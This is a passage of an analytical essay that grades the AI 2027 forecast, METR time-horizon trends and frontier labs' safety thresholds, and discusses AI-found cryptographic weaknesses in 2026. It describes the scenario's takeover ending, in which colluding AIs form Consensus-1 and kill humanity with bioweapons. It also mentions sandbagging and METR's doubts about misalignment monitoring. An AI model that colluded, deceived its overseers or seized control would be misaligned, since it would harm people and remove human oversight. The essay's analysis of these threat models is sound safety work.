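The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, which is a weaker claim than saying it would probably arrive by the end of that year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the year by which the cumulative chance passes 50%, is 2029. Kokotajlo's own median had already slipped to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which adds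 that changing the date in the story would have been annoying. The team added a clarification in November 2025 because so many readers had taken the title for a firmer prediction than it was.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It gave a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that it got many things wrong but credit it with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out its steps), the use of more computing power on each answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Its record is more mixed across a fuller list of its main claims.

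| Kokotajlo in August 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022: chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | Right |
| Users get more out of models by linking several prompts together | Right in spirit. Models learned to write out the steps themselves |
| 2023: the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars | Roughly right. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million |
| 2024: the largest training runs stop growing for a while | About right for that year |
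| 2024: excitement about AI fades | Wrong |
| 2024: America and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the main controls came in 2022 |
| 2025: AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Right, but Meta's Cicero did it in 2022 |
| Mid-2020s: AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into hostile camps | Mostly wrong |
| 2026: capable assistants combine a language model with training by trial and error | Right, though he expected them to train largely on games, and developers relied more on maths and programming |

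The forecasts about Diplomacy and export controls would both fail under the date rule that Fye and colleagues used, because they came true too early. The propaganda forecast is the most important miss, because propaganda was a main theme of the 2021 text. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes one of the AI 2027 authors as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

This is still an impressive record, and probably the best evidence that a detailed scenario can remain accurate after inventions its author did not have. Researchers popularized chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in 2024. Neither made Kokotajlo's scenario obsolete, because he had described what people would want from language models and roughly how they might get it. The ingredients, large models and trial-and-error training, already existed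 in 2021. The inventions were new combinations of these known parts, and Popper's argument does not rule out predicting such combinations.

We can learn less from the record about forecasting catastrophe. People remember *What 2026 Looks Like* because its predictions held up well, and nobody has collected the other AI scenarios of 2021 to check their accuracy. Kokotajlo also stopped before the hard part, the arrival of human-level AI. In an introduction to AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says that he had meant to continue that far but "chickened out".

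### The time horizon

AI 2027's timelines model started from a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes the people. It then fits a curve for each model, in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, and equals a quarter of h if b is 1.

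According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons used to double every seven months, or slightly more than triple each year, but have recently grown about tenfold a year. They kept growing as developers moved from simply enlarging models to training them to reason. Kott described a similar pattern in weapons, where new inventions kept an old trend going. In both cases, though, the speed changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. For three of the four measures, including METR's, two separate straight lines predicted best, and the faster growth was apparently due to reasoning models.

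An extrapolation can be right that growth will continue but badly wrong about its speed. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

That estimate also shows that the trend could stop being useful if the tasks become too easy. Claude could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is about 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year's growth even at the recent speed. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities are getting harder to measure.

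The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady line on METR's chart need not mean steady progress.

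The biggest problem is that the horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it about 20 times higher for software tasks that are easy to check than for METR's usual tasks. For ordinary work inside AI companies, it is lower than for METR's tasks, by a factor of two or three according to Redwood Research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with figures from inside OpenAI and finds a factor of 133, which would put the real horizon at about 12 minutes.

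Naam's figure may exaggerate the gap, since models fail at some real tasks for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible for anyone, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But even the smaller gap matters for AI 2027, because OpenBrain has to automate its actual research, not a set of test problems.

### The curve that reaches infinity

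In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal took the timelines model apart. The team had put roughly 40% of its probability on steady doubling of METR's 80% horizon, and about as much on a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then infinitely many doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T ÷ 0.1 months.

The team's central estimate for T was 4.5 months, so the total is 45 months. If those months are counted from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029, whatever its initial length.

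This makes the model's forecast depend surprisingly little on what AI could do in 2025. Lifland assumed that a superhuman programmer would need a horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes, the estimate for early 2025, takes 16.3 doublings, or about 37 months on the faster curve. If the best AI of 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, it would have needed 26.1 doublings, but these would have taken only about 42 months. A starting horizon 900 times shorter would therefore have delayed the superhuman programmer by about five months, compared with 44 months under steady doubling.

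An infinite horizon is a coherent idea, because an AI that could do any job a person can do, however long, would have one. But the 10% figure then largely determines the date, and the original model kept it fixed in every simulation of the faster curve. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite in late 2032. Lifland's next version let the figure vary.

The team cited the fact that companies were releasing models sooner after training as an argument for faster growth, but it means that models improved more slowly than their release dates suggest. If a company holds one model back for seven months and its successor for one month, and releases them a year apart, it finished training them 18 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

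AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. It said the alternative to modelling was "vibes", and it thought vibes and a model together were better than vibes alone. That is a fair defence of having a model, but it doesn't justify this curve. The team has since conceded a good deal. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated programmer would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about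 the shape of the curve.

### The score so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on time.

| AI 2027 on 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
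| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Its value reaches $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| It is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
| Agents are impressive but unreliable, and few ordinary people use them | Right |
| Chatbots no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Doubtful, since Grok called itself "MechaHitler" |

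The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. A simple mean of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. They also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace on a corrected version. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace overall, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, and the scenario's superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

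Forecasts of recent AI progress were rarely too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little. Those who had expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies. A forecast that came true at three-quarters speed may therefore have been closer than what most experts believed at the time.

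No one has fully graded the scenario's predictions for 2026 yet. In April an outside project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 27 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind; most of the others were just emerging or could not yet be tested. The project also likened Anthropic's model Mythos to Agent-2, which OpenBrain withholds from the public in January 2027 partly because it is so good at hacking. But China has not merged its AI companies into a single national effort, which it begins to do in the scenario in mid-2026. A few leaders would make that decision, and Bloch also found decisions of this kind the hardest to predict.

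The team's dates have moved in both directions, though not always for the same milestone.

| Date of forecast | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence most likely in 2027; Kokotajlo's median for rapid self-improvement is 2028 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves full automation of coding to mid-2028 |
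| November 2026 | AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |

The April revision comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the November one from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The latest revision was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Software accounts for about half of progress, so the scenario's overall rate would be roughly 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.45 times normal. The team calculated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. According to its latest model, which was less than three months old, the chance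 of this was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up. AI 2027 also needs AI that speeds up AI research to soon beat experts in every other field. Tadepalli objects that the report is evidence only about AI research, and that data in other fields may be slow to collect.

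### A surprise in mathematics

The scenario's main narrative for 2025 and 2026 mentions no breakthrough in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

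This is an omission, so it does not lower AI 2027's score in any of the gradings. Skill at mathematics was also foreseeable from the scenario's own premises. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, and OpenBrain trains its successor by trial and error on difficult tasks. A mathematical proof is about as well specified as a task can be, since a computer can check it, so someone who asked what else such a system would be good at might have predicted mathematics.

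The omission barely affects the plot, since no step requires AI to be bad at mathematics. It is less clear whether the proofs make the plot more plausible. OpenBrain's progress depends partly on "research taste", the ability to choose what to study and which experiments to run. In January 2027, Agent-2 matches the weakest quarter of the company's scientists at this. People gave OpenAI's model about 4,000 problems already known to be important, so it did not have to choose its own. It fully or partly solved some of them.

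METR's latest tests are more relevant to taste. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR tested public models, and the companies have better ones, so the results do not refute the November forecast. But they are evidence that AI can prove famous theorems and still lack an ability the story depends on.

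### Buterin's objection

Most critics disputed the dates, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the ending. In the race version, an AI called Consensus-1 fills the land with factories and then, in mid-2030, releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone unnoticed, a chemical spray triggers them, and drones hunt down the survivors. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, though in the same story medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

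Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut airborne transmission by a factor of four, tests that tell people at once that they are infected by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. If these effects multiply, that gives

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Someone with measles infects up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would bring the number down to about one, the point at which an epidemic stops growing. The factor of three is the doubtful one, because it requires tests that can recognize a new virus. Without it, the total reduction is only sixfold, and a disease as contagious as measles would still spread. Buterin therefore also wants constant genetic monitoring of the environment, which could detect an unfamiliar virus while it was still spreading unnoticed.

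He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with a very good bug-finding AI could fix flaws in their code before release, and people could use their own AI to check what a more powerful one tells them. He doesn't promise that people would win, and he concedes that his biological defences would not cover tiny killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). But the risk that an attack would partly fail could still deter an AI that already has a strong position and a lot to lose, which is close to Brodie's argument about surviving bombs.

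The objection doesn't affect most of the plot. AI could still automate research, China could still steal Agent-2, and people could still lose control of their most important systems, even if every building had clean air. But the quick and complete killing in 2030 requires weak defences, and so does the conclusion that survival depends entirely on whether the leading AI is benevolent.

The best reply to Buterin's argument is in the scenario itself. His argument, as he says, needs independent defenders: local security forces that the leading AI does not run, computers it cannot break into, and people it has not persuaded to give up. In the race ending, the second-strongest AI, the Chinese one, makes a deal with OpenBrain's and they create Consensus-1 together, so it would not help people install defenses such as ultraviolet lamps. By then governments also get much of their advice from the AI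 that will attack them. Someone arguing for the scenario could add that the AI would not need the virus, since if it controlled the factories and the army it would have other ways to kill people.

The disagreement is mostly about whether one AI, or an alliance of AIs, gets so far ahead that nobody independent can keep up. Events since 2025 somewhat support Buterin's view, because Lifland and Kokotajlo found the leading companies closer together than the scenario assumed. But several equally capable AIs protect people only if the AIs don't cooperate against them, and the closeness of the race isn't evidence about whether they would.

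### Why write the details at all?

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that many people talk about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that the team wanted to fill that gap. Its members say that writing out the full scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Gloor gave much the same reason for writing scenarios after his own mistakes about Covid.

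If Bloch had tried to write a detailed scenario set in Petrograd in the third winter of the war, he would have had to decide whether bread reached the city. He might then have noticed that his warning about railways undercut his confidence in Russia's food supply.

Writing out a scenario also lets other people find its mistakes. Buterin could point to a contradiction only because AI 2027 specified a cure for cancer in one year and defenceless cities in the next. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name the weapon a superintelligence would use, which protects their forecast from this kind of criticism. But a city council could not use their forecast to decide whether better ventilation is worth buying.

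## Capability thresholds and the cryptography findings of 2026

AI developers face a choice like the city council's whenever they train a stronger model, because they have to decide which safeguards to pay for before they release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for this. Most of the policies start from abilities that models have now or may have soon, and turn a threat model into a rule in four steps:

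1. The developer names an ability that would make a catastrophe more likely.
2. It chooses tests that can detect the ability.
3. It sets a threshold, the level at which the ability becomes dangerous.
4. It specifies the safeguards that a model needs at that level.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and, before releasing it, add safeguards against misuse. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework has similar thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI that improves itself.

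The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 is less mechanical. Its four thresholds concern help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. It doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone, because if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It has also stopped writing fixed lists of safeguards for future models and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is more flexible, but outsiders will find it harder to show that Anthropic has broken its own rule.

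Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the April 2026 version, explains that the company has added a lower set of "tracked" levels. These trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but not yet critical.

### Risks that are not on the list

OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is "plausible" if someone can identify how an AI ability could lead to it, and "measurable" if someone can build a test for that ability. An ability that nobody has thought of fails both criteria, however dangerous it is.

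OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for risks that don't meet the criteria. It includes help with nuclear weapons and models that deliberately do badly on tests. The list can include dangers that people can describe but not yet measure. OpenAI reviews its main list periodically and when it learns something significant.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain in it how it chose the threat models it assessed. Readers can therefore ask why a threat model was left out, though Anthropic's policy sets no standard for how hard the company must look for new threats. Google DeepMind (2025) includes "systematic risk identification" in its assessments, and the company promises on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework* to develop its own policy as it identifies new risks.

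The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes further. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using evidence such as past incidents and lessons from similar models. Their tests must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the code and a Californian law.

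Open-ended testing is the most useful of these provisions for an unforeseen ability because testers can find something they weren't looking for, but they still have to recognize that it is dangerous. Fermi's group, for example, split uranium in 1934 but thought it had made a new element.

### The case for starting from present abilities

The main argument for thresholds is that people can test the claims behind them. A developer can find out whether a model helps a novice make a known poison, and an independent laboratory can repeat the test, whereas nobody can run an experiment today on a superintelligence.

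Thresholds can also describe an ability before any model has it. In April 2025, OpenAI set its Critical threshold for cyberattack at a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the company's model Astra was the first to meet this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had correctly forecast the ability and committed to a response more than a year before it needed one.

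The other argument is that thresholds tie costs to evidence. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and the harm would cost $200 billion. Then the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the harm by more than

$200 million ÷ $200 billion = 0.1 percentage points.

Test results can move an estimate across that line in either direction. In 2024 Anthropic decided that its original threshold for an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not justify stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. A company that tried to guard against every imaginable danger would have no such basis for dropping a safeguard.

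### What Anthropic found about lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results about encryption that its AI had found, which make a good test of this approach.

Most of the older encryption that protects the internet relies on the difficulty of either factoring large numbers or solving a problem about points on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could do both, so the American standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and breaking the encryption amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given position. ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography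 results* (Ryan, 2026). ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, is less widespread.

Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Cryptographers had assumed that the pattern did not help an attacker much. Anthropic's main result is an algorithm for quantum computers that exploits it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the number of steps as roughly

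n^(c × log n),

where n is the size of each structured piece of the lattice and c depends on how many pieces there are. As n grows, this increases far more slowly than the exponential cost that cryptographers had expected. But a slowly growing number can start out enormous. Some invented figures show how. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one n^(20 × log₂ n).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
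|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

In this example the new attack is much better for very large lattices and useless for small ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256 and increase their security by adding more pieces of that size. CIRG estimated that using the attack to break even the weakest versions of these standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, whereas the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

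The result did not break the standards. Anthropic also found no better attack for ordinary computers on any of the main lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

The panel nevertheless expects people to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far less effort. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organizations to move to them faster.

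Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, even found the result reassuring in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He reasoned that AI companies were evidently attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best they had found. How reassuring that is depends on how hard they tried, so the panel asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

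### The findings nobody has published

The lattice results are easy to confuse with a more serious discovery. On 2 December American officials announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have nothing to do with lattices or NIST's post-quantum standards.

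Neither the companies nor the government will name the systems. Valsorda compared the National Security Agency's guidance with its earlier advice and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites use widely, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) relays a similar report that the security expert Bruce Schneier had from a source he considers reliable. Soghoian includes Schneier's warning that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do, and also notes that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work.

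### Had any threshold covered this?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's thresholds mention mathematical attacks on encryption. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its closest threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, and lists energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples. Codebreaking would fit easily, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

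OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds come closer to covering flaws in ciphers. They concern models that find and exploit vulnerabilities, which could include such flaws if read broadly. But the examples and safeguards suggest that OpenAI had software in mind, where each flaw affects one product and its maker can fix it. A flaw in a cipher's mathematics affects every product that uses the cipher, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Google DeepMind's 2025 cyberattack threshold depends on how much harm a model could help to cause, so a broken cipher could count regardless of how it was broken.

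The companies were aware of the danger, however. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two earlier attacks by its model Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature system called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. According to Willison (2026), the model worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of about $100,000, and people intervened mainly to encourage it not to give up. As part of the same work, researchers built a test called CryptanalysisBench. So by the end of July there was public evidence that AI might break ciphers, and a way to measure that ability. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test for it before releasing models.

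The omission in the thresholds mattered in one respect. No published rule covered whom a company should tell if its AI broke an important cipher, or how long it should keep the discovery secret, so the companies decided case by case. Anthropic gave outside cryptographers two weeks with the lattice results before publishing them. Both companies took the other findings to the American government and restricted access to them. These decisions look sensible so far, but outsiders have no earlier commitment to compare them with.

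Adding encryption to the list would not have solved this, because thresholds mostly control who can use a model, and in this case the discovery itself was dangerous. If OpenAI and Anthropic had deleted the models that made it, the ciphers would have been just as weak, and another laboratory or a foreign government could have found the same flaw. Popper's argument applies too, since nobody could have written a threshold for the particular attack without already knowing it. People could, however, have made ciphers easier to replace in advance.

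### Replacing a cipher before anyone knows how it will fail

Cryptographic agility is the practice of building systems so that their owners can replace a broken cipher quickly. To do this, an organization needs a list of everywhere it uses each cipher, a tested alternative, a secure way to send out the update, and the ability to switch off the old cipher afterwards. Its programs should also call ciphers through a common interface, so that engineers can change one without rewriting the code around it.

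An engineer can prepare for a cipher to fail without knowing the mathematics that will break it, just as Crookes could argue for a new source of nitrogen without knowing Haber's process.

CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine ciphers that rest on different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. Many browsers already combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. If each cipher has a 10% chance of failing within ten years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

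0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

If one advance would break both, the chance of both being broken is 10%. AI makes it less safe to assume that the two would fail independently, because the same models can now work on every kind of cipher. In the autumn of 2026, people learned of weaknesses in older encryption and of an attack on its lattice-based replacement within a week of each other. AI made both findings, although they are mathematically unrelated and the lattice attack is not practical.

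Agility also does nothing for messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the cipher takes y years, and an attacker will be able to break it in z years, some data will be exposed when

x + y > z.

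If a hospital must keep medical records private for 20 years and needs five years to change its encryption, the records are at risk from any break in the next 25 years. If the hospital could change its encryption in one year, they would still be at risk from a break in the next 21.

Digital signatures present a different problem because computers use them to check that a software update is genuine. An attacker who can forge signatures could send out a false update in place of the repair, so the update system has to change its signatures first, or accept two kinds from the start. Supporting several ciphers is also risky. Attackers have sometimes tricked two computers into using the weakest cipher they had in common, so switching off the old cipher matters as much as adding the new one.

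Experts disagreed about how quickly to act, partly because they were answering different questions. On 1 December, before the officials' announcement, Ryan told organizations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for the moment, because a rushed change was more likely to expose their secrets than the new attack was. Since then, the advice to organizations still using older encryption has been to move faster. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected their own move to take several more years, now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Soghoian worries that panic will make such changes expensive and cause systems to fail. An organization that had already built agile systems could change quickly with less of this risk.

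### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how a policy based on tests can come to depend on a forecast. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with even greater acceleration likely to follow. Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, a year brings two years' progress, or

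9 × 9 = 81 times.

Under the policy, a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

It makes sense to let a company act on an expected doubling because the preparations take time. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include research into far stronger security and detailed logs of all its important AI development, and a company that waited until it had measured the doubling might start too late. But an independent laboratory can't repeat an expectation as it can repeat a test. METR's November estimate that the pace had already roughly doubled suggests that the expectation was reasonable, though outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind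 it.

METR had already examined another part of Anthropic's policy in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

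If a risk is low mainly because models are limited, it can be relied on to stay low only while those limits remain. Less than a month after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it expected progress to double. A risk report may therefore be correct when a company writes it and out of date by the time the next one is due, even if none of its test results were wrong.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company needs a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which was then 16 months old.

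### The June withdrawal

In 2026 the US government intervened in model releases in ways these policies had not provided for. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to new models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

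Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework provides for a forced withdrawal. Anthropic mentions export controls only as a reason for redacting parts of a risk report. It issued a new version of its policy a week after the models returned, but none of the five listed changes concerns forced withdrawal. OpenAI's framework provides for considering legal requirements in risk assessments and consulting the government about nuclear dangers, but has no plan for losing permission to offer a model.

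Safety policies address the dangers of a developer's models, but they also make assumptions about who decides. Anthropic has commitments that depend on what its competitors do, including one to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained, but it has none that depend on what the government does. A developer could argue, with some justification, that dealing with the government is a job for its lawyers, but suddenly withdrawing a model can also affect safety directly. For example, people defending a hospital's computers might rely on the model to find flaws and lose it overnight.

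The withdrawal required neither new technology nor a new legal instrument. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending export controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numbers that make a trained model work. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Someone who had followed this could have foreseen that a government might use export controls against a model, but probably not when, or that the first target would be an American company's product. AI 2027 came closer to foreseeing this than the safety policies did, because in its slowdown ending the American government uses emergency powers to take computing power from OpenBrain's rivals.

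The government may now also restrict the testing that thresholds depend on. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency had reportedly also proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a requirement that it see the findings first. Keeping dangerous discoveries secret is an understandable aim, but if AI companies cannot test whether their models can break ciphers, they may release one that can, and users could discover this before the company does.

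## Resilience or restraint when the danger cannot be named

Cryptographic agility and the NSA's reported halt to AI research on ciphers are opposite responses to not knowing which cipher will fail next. People who worry about AI catastrophe more broadly are divided in much the same way. They agree that nobody can name the decisive invention in advance, but some want to strengthen society's defences and others want to stop developing more powerful AI.

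The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what dangers will emerge, and that governments therefore need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists, responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They think restrictions create a single barrier that could fail if an unexpected breakthrough made training cheap, whereas defences spread across society would still help.

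### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities

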